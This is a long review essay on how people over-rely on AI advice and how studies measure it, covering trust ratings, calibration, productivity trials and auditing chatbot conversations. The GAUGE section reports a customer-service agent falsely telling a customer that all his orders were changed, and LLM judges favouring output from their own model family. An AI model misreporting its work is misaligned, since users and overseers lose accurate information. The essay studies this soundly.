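Planting errors lets researchers decide at random who sees a mistake, so they can measure what the mistake does. What they learn is how susceptible people are when the AI fails. How often people come to harm in ordinary use also depends on how often the AI fails:

accepted errors per 100 questions = 100 × the AI's error rate × the share of wrong answers that people accept

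Suppose people consult an AI on every question and accept 80% of its wrong answers. If it errs on 5 questions in 100, they accept 4 errors; if it errs on 50, as in Shaw and Nave's experiments, they accept 40. They are equally susceptible in both cases but accept ten times as many errors in the second.

The balance of benefit and harm also depends on how often the assistant is wrong. With the accuracy rates from Shaw and Nave's first experiment, an assistant that erred on 5% of the puzzles would raise people's accuracy from 46% to about 69%. People would do better without it only if it erred on more than about 64% of them. These estimates give equal weight to right answers gained and lost, which would often be inappropriate in medicine.

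The calculation also assumes that people accept wrong answers at the same rate however rare those answers are. But people may become less careful after a long run of good answers and more suspicious after frequent errors. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) showed physicians an AI assistant's unaltered answers, including its errors. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw the answers and sources from the assistant, called CORA, and could then revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

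The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions (12.5%). Physicians had started with the right answer in 48 of those 92 and abandoned it in 17, a susceptibility of 35% (an RSR of about 0.65). Those 17 cases make up only 2.3% of all decisions. CORA might err more often in practice, because Chanda and colleagues used only questions for which CORA rated the evidence it had found as sufficient, fewer than half of their collection. Physicians may also have corrected some answers simply because they thought about the question again.

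The harm was even rarer in a randomised trial of an AI model that interprets lung tissue. The model isn't a chat assistant, but the trial counted harm the same way. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Only 12 observations (0.2% of the total) met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error.

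Planted errors may also differ in kind from natural ones. Shaw and Nave chose the most tempting wrong answer to each puzzle, and the researchers in Pakistan deliberately inserted clinically significant errors. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a trial of AMIE, a language model that helped general cardiologists assess complex cases. The cardiologists found clinically significant invented information in 6.5% of its responses, but often described it as mild. In one example, the model assumed a patient's sex. The true rate may be higher, because the cardiologists could report only what they noticed.

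### What changes over-reliance?

The clearest improvement came from combining payment with feedback. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. When they consulted the assistant, they rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed more of its right answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more sceptical.

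However, wrong advice was no less harmful compared with working alone. Each participant also solved one puzzle without the assistant. Payment and feedback raised accuracy on that puzzle from 42.4% to 64.2%, and on puzzles with faulty advice from 30.7% to 45.5%. Faulty advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 12 points in the control group and 19 points in the group with payment and feedback. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, since the unaided figures rest on one puzzle per person, but there is no sign that payment and feedback reduced the harm. The experiment also can't separate the effect of payment from that of feedback, which let people discover how unreliable the assistant was.

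Payment alone had a smaller effect in the film experiments, raising the share of correct answers from 7–11% to 14–17% when AI was available. These experiments could not have detected a move towards under-reliance, because the advice was so bad that ignoring all of it would have been a good strategy.

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a 30-second time limit lowered accuracy but barely changed how often people followed wrong advice after asking for it (72.3% with the limit, 74.6% without). They followed right advice less often under the limit (67.4%, against 80.3% without), which might suggest under-reliance, but Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the limit affected the two kinds of advice differently.

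The physicians in Pakistan were still susceptible to faulty advice after training. The training may have helped them, but the trial could not test this because it had no untrained group.

Explanations have not reliably prevented over-reliance. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Source citations had mixed effects in Chanda and colleagues' study, where finding them convincing was associated with over-reliance and finding them unconvincing with under-reliance. When CORA was wrong and the physician had started with the right answer, physicians who thought at least one citation supported CORA kept their own answer in 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 for those who saw no support. When CORA was right and the physician had started out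 wrong, physicians adopted its answer in 93 of 121 cases if they saw support and in 17 of 50 if they did not.

Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations at random, so these figures don't show that the citations caused the difference. Physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so those already persuaded by the answer may have been more inclined to find support for it.

Warning people about particular cases looks more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. The ratings were averages from three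 other language models. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

An overall score doesn't show whether the physicians used good advice as readily as before. Because half the cases contained errors, becoming more suspicious of all advice could improve the average even if it made physicians reject some sound recommendations. In ordinary use, where errors are rarer, the same suspicion could do more harm than good. The traffic light might also work less well on natural errors. Researchers had planted the errors in ChatGPT's recommendations, so there was no particular reason for the other three models to make the same ones. Different models can also get the same question wrong when no errors are planted, as three did with Monica's vehicle, although their wrong answers differed and comparing them could have exposed the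 disagreement.

Making doctors more sceptical could do harm if they already ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without access to a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access, so the physicians with access gained little from a model that was, on average, better at the task.

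## Does stated trust show whether people over-rely?

In everyday use, often nobody knows which of an AI's answers were wrong, so researchers can't count the errors people accepted. It is much easier to ask people how much they trust the AI. If people who reported more trust also accepted more wrong answers, questionnaires could replace experiments.

### How researchers ask about trust

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) describes several ways to ask users how much they trust a system. The Trust in Automation questionnaire (Körber, 2018) covers six topics: how reliable and competent the system seems, how predictable it is, how familiar the user is with it, what the user thinks of the developers' intentions, how readily the user trusts in general, and how much the user trusts automation overall. A researcher who averages the answers can't tell a user who has found the system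 accurate from one who merely thinks well of the company behind it.

Other researchers ask for a single trust rating, for example from 0 to 10. People can answer this quickly enough to repeat it after every task, so researchers can track how their trust changes as the AI succeeds and fails. A third approach is to ask about accuracy, either of the AI in general ("how many of its answers are right?") or of one answer ("how likely is it that this is right?").

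Only people's estimates of an AI's accuracy can be compared directly with its performance. Someone who rates their trust at 7 out of 10 isn't claiming that the AI is right 70% of the time, so there is no correct value to check the 7 against.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Two users, Ana and Ben, estimate how likely each answer is to be right. Both average 85%, so they overtrust the AI by 15 points. But Ana gives every answer 85%, while Ben gives 100% to each right answer and 50% to each wrong one.

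Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, use two measures that help to describe the difference. To calculate the expected calibration error, a researcher groups the answers by the confidence people gave them, finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

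calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|

All of Ana's answers fall into one group, with a gap of 15 points. Ben's fall into two groups, with a gap of 0 for the 70 right answers and 50 points for the 30 wrong ones. His weighted average gap is therefore also 15 points (0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 50).

The other measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties usually counted as half. It measures discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

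| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the 70 right answers | 85% | 100% |
| Confidence in the 30 wrong answers | 85% | 50% |
| Average confidence | 85% | 85% |
| Calibration error | 15 points | 15 points |
| AUC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Wrong answers accepted, if the user accepts anything rated 80% or more | 30 | 0 |

If Ana knew the AI's true accuracy, she could lower every rating to 70%. Her calibration error would fall to zero, but she still couldn't tell which 30 answers were wrong. Calibration on average helps people decide how much to check an AI's answers, while discrimination helps them decide which ones to check. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of the law-test experiment suggests that discrimination can matter more, since most of the loss there came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

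### High and low trust among doctors

Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments are good evidence that trust ratings are related to reliance. Twenty doctors each diagnosed 30 written cases in the two-step design, choosing from four possible diagnoses per case. A simulated AI, which was right 71% of the time, gave its diagnosis and its confidence. After each case, the doctor learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Srinivasan and Thomason compared this rating with what the doctor did on the next case, counting only cases in which the doctor's first answer differed from the AI's.

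Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Laypeople answering school science questions showed a similar pattern. Across the three versions of the study, trust correlated with switching to the AI's answer (0.80 to 0.95) and with accepting wrong answers (0.50 to 0.78).

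These correlations are high partly because Srinivasan and Thomason grouped the decisions by trust rating and correlated the group averages, which removes most of the variation between people and cases. A trust rating predicts a single decision much less well. If people's trust had been high for half the misdiagnoses and lower for the other half, acceptance rates of 26% and 8% would mean a correlation of only about 0.24 between high trust and accepting a particular misdiagnosis.

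The experiment also doesn't show that trust caused the difference. The doctors who gave high ratings may have been the least sure of their own diagnoses. The two acceptance rates are based on at most about 170 misdiagnoses. The doctors also learned the right answer after every case, which rarely happens at work.

Even if trust causes people to follow the AI more, a trust rating can't show whether they rely on it appropriately, because people with high trust accept more right advice as well as more wrong advice. The doctors rejected 74% of misdiagnoses even when their trust was high, so treating a high rating as a sign of over-reliance would usually have been a mistake. Doctors with low trust often relied on the AI too little, rejecting about two-thirds of the correct diagnoses that differed from their own.

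Trust and reliance can also change by different amounts. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies of AI use under risk or uncertainty. In an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, people's trust ratings fell after the AI made errors, but their reliance fell less. In another, by Fahnenstich and colleagues, presenting a decision as risky affected stated trust more than actual reliance. The other four studies did not measure changes in reliance, so the evidence comes from only two experiments. Fike and colleagues report that none of the six studies used a formal calibration analysis.

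### What readers infer from a model's wording

A language model's internal probabilities contain some information about whether its answer is right, but a chatbot user normally has only the answer's wording to judge it by. Steyvers and colleagues tested how much of the information in those probabilities reaches users. They recruited 301 people online, showed them questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. The researchers computed the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, and did not show it to participants.

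The models' internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60. This means that, given one right and one wrong answer, they would have rated the right one higher about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 for guessing. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were hardly better. For answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, their AUC was 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the others, with no evidence that the difference was real.

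Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy, but the choice of questions probably contributed to this. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions across levels of model confidence, including many that the models were unsure about. The models got between 50% and 63% right. A participant could reasonably have expected a chatbot's usual accuracy and so overestimated how well the models did on these questions. The choice of questions doesn't explain why participants rated right answers only slightly higher than wrong ones.

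Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The average AUC for this ability was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when participants saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Participants did give lower ratings to answers that began "I am not sure" than to those that began "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure".

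Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, and both calibration and discrimination were better than with ordinary explanations. They selected these ratings from existing data, so a trial with new participants could turn out differently. Participants' own answers did not become more accurate, because participants seldom knew enough to replace an answer they doubted. Someone who can look up the answer or run a test might benefit more from a warning that the model is unsure.

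Better wording can't make a model's confidence a more accurate guide to which of its answers are right. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) collects published results in which confidence signals usually have an AUC of 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In one of its examples, reducing a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would mean discarding more than half of its correct ones.

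### High-confidence and low-confidence labels

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested what happens when an AI's stated confidence is misleading. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each, again in the two-step design. A simulated AI labelled each of its answers as high, medium or low confidence, and it was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles.

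Fregosi and colleagues call a label well calibrated if the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Labels were well calibrated on eight puzzles and miscalibrated on seven, and the remaining five had medium confidence. This use of "calibrated" is stricter than in Ana and Ben's case, where it concerned averages. On the eight well-calibrated puzzles, the label showed whether the answer was right, so it provided the discrimination that Ana lacked.

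Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) on puzzles with well-calibrated labels and by 2 points (0 to 4) on puzzles with miscalibrated labels. When the labels were miscalibrated, people more often switched from a right answer to a wrong one, and they rejected most of the right advice that could have corrected them.

Participants could have produced these figures by following high-confidence advice and resisting low-confidence advice, which is a simpler explanation than Fregosi and colleagues' suggestion that they may have sensed when a label was misleading. In this design, the miscalibrated labels on wrong advice were the high-confidence ones, so people who went by stated confidence would have done well on the first set of puzzles and badly on the second without detecting anything. The puzzles also came in a fixed order, and each always had the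 same advice and label, so some of the difference could come from the puzzles themselves.

Participants also rated how useful the AI's advice was for each puzzle, on a four-point scale. The average was 2.21 for well-calibrated advice and 2.09 for miscalibrated advice, although well-calibrated advice improved accuracy about ten times as much. The gap was larger between high-confidence advice (2.48) and low-confidence advice (1.87). The ratings therefore depended more on how sure the AI sounded than on how much it helped.

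### Believed and measured speed

People may judge their own work better than they judge individual answers, since they were there while it happened. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, for each task, whether the developer could use AI tools, mostly the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models.

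The developers forecast that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%, and after the study they believed the reduction had been 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. A job that took 119 minutes with AI would have taken about 100 minutes without it, but the developers' estimate implies about 149.

The measured times were also self-reported. The developers wrote down how long they spent on each task, and the researchers collected screen recordings. The developers evidently tracked their working time well enough for the study to use it. They went wrong in comparing that time with how long the same work would have taken without AI, which they could not observe because they did each task only once.

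*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reanalysed the public data and found that the size of the slowdown depends on the method. The typical task took 19% longer, but total hours rose by 24%. With a statistical method suited to so few developers, the confidence interval for the 19% runs from −0.2% to 41.6%. That just includes no effect, but it is not close to the 20% saving the developers believed in, so the evidence that they overestimated the benefit is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. The data also can't show which tasks AI helped with. According to Lijo, they are compatible with AI having saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of tasks.

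METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 others.

| Estimate | Change in time when AI is allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast, early 2025 | −24% | – |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | – |
| Measured, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Measured, later study, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
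| Measured, later study, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The new results suggest that AI had started to save time, although both intervals include zero. In its February update, METR (2026) calls the results very weak evidence about the size of the effect and thinks the true saving was probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Lower pay probably also discouraged some people. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they did other work while they waited.

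A developer who reports a speedup today may therefore be right that they work faster, but there is still little reason to accept the size of the speedup they report. In late 2025, 132 Anthropic engineers reported a 50% productivity boost in a company survey, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly. Without a measured comparison, no one can tell how much of that boost is real.

"Productivity" can also mean different things to different people. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much faster they worked. The two can differ because people take on different tasks when they have AI. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in ten minutes that would have taken a day by hand. If they would never have spent a day on it, the chart may be worth much less than a day's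 work.

### Saving time by not checking

Even a correct report of time saved doesn't rule out over-reliance, since skipping the check saves time. Lijo discusses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants worked on a business problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants with GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it took 26.2 minutes on average, compared with 37.7 minutes for those without AI, so a consultant could have truthfully reported that the model saved 11 minutes. But those with GPT-4 were right only 60.0% of the time, compared with 84.5% for those without AI.

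Lijo also gives a mathematical model of how misplaced trust affects working time. In the model, a worker checks an AI's draft for as long as checking seems worthwhile. Suppose that finding an error, if there is one, takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten minutes, and undoing the damage from a missed error takes ten hours. A worker who believes that the AI errs a tenth as often as it does will stop checking too early and finish about 12 minutes sooner. But after including the time spent undoing missed errors, the mistaken belief adds an average of 33.5 minutes per task. Overestimating the error rate tenfold adds only about 7 minutes, all of it unnecessary checking.

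These figures apply if the AI makes errors in more than about 8.5% of its drafts, and they depend on the assumed costs. The model explains why an overtrusting user might sincerely report a large benefit. The user sees the minutes saved, but the missed errors may turn up much later and take up somebody else's time.

### What questionnaires are good for

Trust ratings can show when a person may need help. In one of Srinivasan and Thomason's later experiments, 60 people answered science questions with Llama 3.1, a real language model. For half of them, the system added an argument against the model's answer when the participant's trust was above 8, and an argument for it when trust was below 5. At high trust, participants accepted 42.4% of wrong answers that differed from their own, compared with 56.4% without the added arguments. At low trust, they rejected 44.4% of right ones, compared with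 65.1% without the arguments. In the experiments with a simulated AI, showing the arguments all the time generally worked less well than showing them only when trust was high or low.

Asking people may also be the only practical way to learn how much they trust an AI. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five methods of predicting trust from the record of the interaction, such as how often the AI had recently been right. The best method's predictions had a correlation of 0.51 with the reported ratings, and all five methods were poor at detecting moments of high or low trust. Asking seems to do little harm, since people who rated their trust accepted 34.8% of wrong advice, compared with 37.2% for people who were not asked.

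Questionnaires are also useful for learning about people's reasons and habits. METR learned from surveys and interviews that developers were withholding tasks, which it could not have learned from the recorded times alone. It is still optimistic that carefully chosen questions, combined with studies of how people spend their time, could provide useful information about productivity. The early-2025 trial suggests asking people how long a particular task took soon after they finish it, and using experiments to measure how working with AI compares with working unaided.

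Researchers can test whether people recognise an AI's mistakes by asking them to rate individual answers and then having someone check a sample of those answers. With enough ratings, this would distinguish Ana from Ben, who would look the same in a survey that asked only how accurate they thought the AI was. Researchers would still need to record what each person did with the answers.

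## Can outside auditors judge what users experience?

Most people who use a chatbot never fill in a questionnaire about it, but the company that runs it usually has the text of their conversations, which an auditor can read. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) gives an example from a customer-service test with simulated customers. A customer asked an agent to change all his pending T-shirt orders to purple. The agent reported that both changes had gone through, and the customer ended the chat satisfied, but one pending order had not changed.

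This customer was satisfied, but the task failed, and he relied on the agent too much by accepting a false report. To judge his satisfaction, an auditor has to work out how he felt. The shop's database shows whether the task succeeded. To establish over-reliance, the auditor needs both the database and some sign that the customer accepted the report.

A satisfaction rating can't reveal over-reliance if the user hasn't noticed the error. When this customer left the chat, he had seen the same messages as if the report had been true, so his rating would have been the same. Someone who notices a false report will probably give a low rating but has usually stopped believing it, so low ratings tend to mark errors that people caught.

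### Cohen's kappa

Researchers often test auditors by checking whether two of them agree. For example, two auditors might each review the same 100 conversations and flag those in which they think the user relied too much on the AI.

| | B flags | B clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| A clears | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 90 conversations, but they would often agree by chance, because both clear most of what they read. If each flagged 15% at random, both would flag the same conversation 2.25% of the time (0.15 × 0.15) and both would clear it 72.25% of the time (0.85 × 0.85), so they would agree on 74.5%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the auditors achieved:

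kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance. If the auditors had both cleared 90 out of 100 conversations, and each had flagged 5 of the remaining 10 that the other cleared, they would have agreed on 90% of the conversations, but kappa would have been about −0.05 because they never flagged the same one.

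Raw agreement can be higher where kappa is lower. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026), language models and people judged whether text was a genuine follow-up message from a user. One model agreed with people on 77% of a set that included many difficult cases, with a kappa of 0.48. Another model agreed with people on 79% of a more typical sample, with a kappa of 0.35. The published figures imply that chance would have produced about 56% agreement in the first case and 67% in the second.

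A high kappa doesn't show that two auditors are right, because the same confident wording can mislead both. Likewise, an LLM judge's agreement with a model's description of itself doesn't show that the description is accurate.

### Satisfaction and success in GAUGE

Companies often choose between versions of a customer-service agent by having one language model play the customer and another score the conversation. Bodhwani and colleagues at Amazon tested whether such scores show that the customer's task succeeded, using retail and airline tasks from a public test called τ²-bench. Language models played customers with six personalities, including cooperative and rude.

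Three people rated 150 of the conversations from 1 to 7. They saw only the messages a customer would see, not the agent's tool calls, and they didn't know whether the task had succeeded. Their instructions were to rate how it felt to be served, and included a warning that an agent can be great to deal with without solving the problem.

A program determined whether each conversation succeeded by checking the final state of the database and whether the agent had told the customer what the task required. For retail tasks, a language model also checked some statements, but this changed the outcome in only 4.5% of the simulations where it applied. Of the 150 conversations, 86 (57.3%) failed.

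The panel rated 40 conversations as satisfactory (an average of at least 5 out of 7), and 23 of these (57.5%) had failed. Of the 110 with lower ratings, 63 (57.3%) had failed. The panel's approval therefore did not indicate whether the customer had got what they asked for, and LLM judges were little better at identifying this.

| Rater | What the rater saw | Rated satisfactory | Of these, failed |
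|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel | visible messages | 40 | 23 (57.5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8, as a shopper | visible messages | 84 | 50 (59.5%) |
| GPT-5.5, as a shopper | visible messages | 126 | 75 (59.5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8, as a supervisor | messages, tool calls, customer's goal | 63 | 30 (47.6%) |
| GPT-5.5, as a supervisor | messages, tool calls, customer's goal | 57 | 29 (50.9%) |

The raters agreed well with one another, scoring 0.79 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for more than two raters and for numerical scales. The two LLM judges' satisfaction scores correlated with the panel's at 0.85 and 0.83, so someone who validated the judges only against the human raters would have concluded that they worked well. The panel's ratings of how helpful the agent seemed were no better a guide to success, since 63.3% of the conversations rated highly for helpfulness had failed.

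This doesn't mean that the panel was careless, because nobody could have found the unchanged T-shirt order by reading the chat, and the instructions had told the panel to rate something other than success. The 57% is also not an estimate of how often customer service fails, because the conversations came from 12 versions of one agent, four of which Bodhwani and colleagues had deliberately crippled. One of the four had to stop after six steps and completed none of its tasks, but the panel gave it an average rating of 4.64, the highest of the four and higher than some of the intact versions.

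In a larger set of 3,691 conversations with 25 agents, 40.2% failed. The failure rate was 20.0% among conversations the supervisor judge accepted and 32.7% among those the shopper judge accepted. Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that a judge's access to evidence matters more than its ability. That is plausible, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the evidence from that of the question, because the supervisor judge was also asked whether the task had been resolved, while the shopper judge was asked only how the conversation felt. The supervisor judge also gave the T-shirt conversation 7 out of 7, so access to evidence doesn't guarantee a right answer.

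Satisfaction was more useful for comparing whole agents. When two agents' success rates differed by at least 10 percentage points, the shopper judge preferred the worse agent in about 10% of pairs, and the Opus supervisor judge did so in under 1%. When the rates were closer, both preferred the worse agent about 30% of the time. Averaging four supervisor judges did not reduce this error. The Claude judges also gave Claude agents relatively generous scores, which is one of several ways judges can favour output like their own.

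### Simulated users and real ones

No real customers took part in the GAUGE customer-service conversations, so the panel was guessing how a customer would have felt. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared simulated users with people in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*. They collected 1,856 conversations in which a language model played the user and 2,124 with 146 human users. In all of them, the user asked an AI assistant for help planning a trip, a meal, a gift or a course of learning.

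Models playing users rated their own satisfaction from 0 to 2 with the amount of detail, the practicality of the plan and the variety of options. Third-party annotators rated the same conversations, and the human users rated their own conversations.

| | Simulated users' own ratings | Annotators' ratings of the same conversations | Human users' ratings of their own conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
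| Detail | 2.00 | 1.87 | 1.65 |
| Practicality | 2.00 | 1.82 | 1.57 |
| Variety | 1.91 | 1.61 | 1.66 |
| Variety, recipes only | 1.59 | 0.65 | 1.69 |

The simulated users gave full marks for practicality in 99.7% of their conversations, while annotators did so in 82.8% of the same conversations. The gap varied with the task. For recipes, annotators gave 52% of conversations the lowest mark for variety, while the simulated users gave it to fewer than 1%. Because the gap varies, subtracting a fixed amount from a simulated user's rating would not correct it.

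The annotators also gave higher ratings for detail and practicality than the human users did, but they were rating different conversations. The human users had talked to assistants from several companies, while the simulated users had talked only to OpenAI's GPT models, so the comparison doesn't show that outsiders are more lenient than users.

The human users' messages gave little sign of how they felt. According to an automated classifier, 72% of their conversations contained no feedback on the assistant's answers, and only about 3% contained any criticism. But the human users gave less than full marks for practicality in 41% of conversations. Nearly all the simulated users gave positive feedback, and 96% promised to follow the advice, compared with 14% of the humans. An auditor who learned to recognise satisfaction from simulated conversations would look for signs that real users rarely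 give.

### Predicting a real user's rating

Auditors often disagree about what would please a user. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators read 175 pairs of conversations and chose the system that the user would find more satisfying, or called it a tie. The two annotators assigned to each pair agreed 47.4% of the time (kappa 0.19), while annotators and LLM judges agreed 59.0% of the time (kappa 0.34). Part of the disagreement came from ties, which annotators chose in 22% of ratings and the two LLM judges in 0.6% and 7.4%. The validation did not compare the judges with users' own ratings, so a judge could agree with the annotators and still be wrong about the user. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five annotators labelled each turn of the conversations, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns.

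Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, compared LLM judges' scores with users' own 1-to-5 ratings of 6,474 assistant replies from the same collection of human planning conversations. General-purpose judges' scores correlated with the users' ratings at only 0.13 to 0.21. A judge that also received a summary of the user's past ratings and preferences from other kinds of task reached 0.36, which corresponds to about 13% of the variation in the ratings.

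A much simpler method, which predicted a rating from the same user's rating of a similar earlier reply, reached 0.33. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from knowing how generously each person rates, rather than from understanding the conversation better.

Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, tried to detect users' dissatisfaction with an answer from the message they wrote next. They used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the answers they found dissatisfying. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% followed such an answer. They scored each detector by the share of its flagged messages that followed a dissatisfying answer, averaged over stricter and looser settings. The best detector scored 33.2%, compared with the 17.8% expected from random flagging.

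A small model trained on these data scored 33.1% when given the user's message and 32.0% when given only the preceding answer, so it could predict dissatisfaction almost as well without the user's reaction. GPT-5.1, which had no such training, scored 25.9% with the message alone and 19.9% when also given the answer. In one case, it wrongly flagged a user as dissatisfied when they had moved on and pasted in a line of code. The dataset is small, so differences of a few points may not hold elsewhere.

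Even a perfect auditor could not match users' ratings exactly, because users are not consistent. In the pilot for *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in language models, one annotator assessed a conversation in which they had been the user. Weeks after choosing between pairs of replies, they correctly predicted 60% of their own choices, slightly below their average of 64% for other people's conversations. This is only one person and one conversation, but it suggests that some of the disagreement between auditors and users comes from inconsistency in the users' ratings.

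### Scoring conversations for dependence

A company can have a model search users' conversations for signs that they rely on a chatbot too much. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who's in Charge?*, using 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will leave someone with false beliefs, make them adopt value judgements that aren't their own, or lead them to act against their values. They also scored signs of dependence, such as a user asking whether to shower or eat first.

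One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each scale. The most common severe problem, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. These scales cover more than over-reliance as defined here, since a user may hand over a personal decision and still get sound advice.

Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is an easy standard to meet on a four-level scale. A judge that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe", so it would exceed 95% on any set with fewer than 5% severe cases. The first model also missed about 10% of the conversations it should have kept.

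A judge needs stricter testing when the problem is rare, because even a low error rate can produce most of the cases it flags. The judge gave a severe rating to 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations, or about 1,140. If it wrongly gave that rating to one harmless conversation in 2,000, about 750 of the 1,140, or roughly two-thirds, would be false alarms. Sharma and colleagues found some errors when they examined groups of flagged conversations. The judge was meant to find users who treated Claude as an authority, but it also flagged users who made Claude call them "Master".

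Sharma and colleagues compared these scores with users' opinions by looking at conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. People choose which conversations to rate, so this may not hold for all users. If it does, a company that trained its chatbot to earn thumbs-up ratings could make the problem worse. But some users may have approved because the advice was good, so the result doesn't show that the judge was right and the users wrong.

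Users and auditors agreed more closely in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The study used automated classifiers to look for 25 emotional cues, including signs that a user depended on ChatGPT for emotional support. Among the roughly 400 users with both classifier results and survey answers, those who said they considered ChatGPT a friend set off the classifiers more often.

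In a separate 28-day trial with 981 participants, the heaviest users reported more emotional dependence at the end, and the classifiers found more emotional cues in their conversations. This doesn't show that the classifiers could identify which individuals felt dependent. The classifiers also did not test for users accepting wrong answers, which is different from emotional dependence.

Phang and colleagues validated each classifier on a small set of internal examples and regard the results as descriptions of broad patterns rather than precise judgements of individual conversations. In the trial, most classifiers checked each message and flagged the whole conversation if any message qualified, which inflates the figures for long conversations. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, it will flag about 5% of harmless five-message conversations and 39% of harmless 50-message ones. Phang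 and colleagues acknowledge this bias and include an analysis that adjusts for it.

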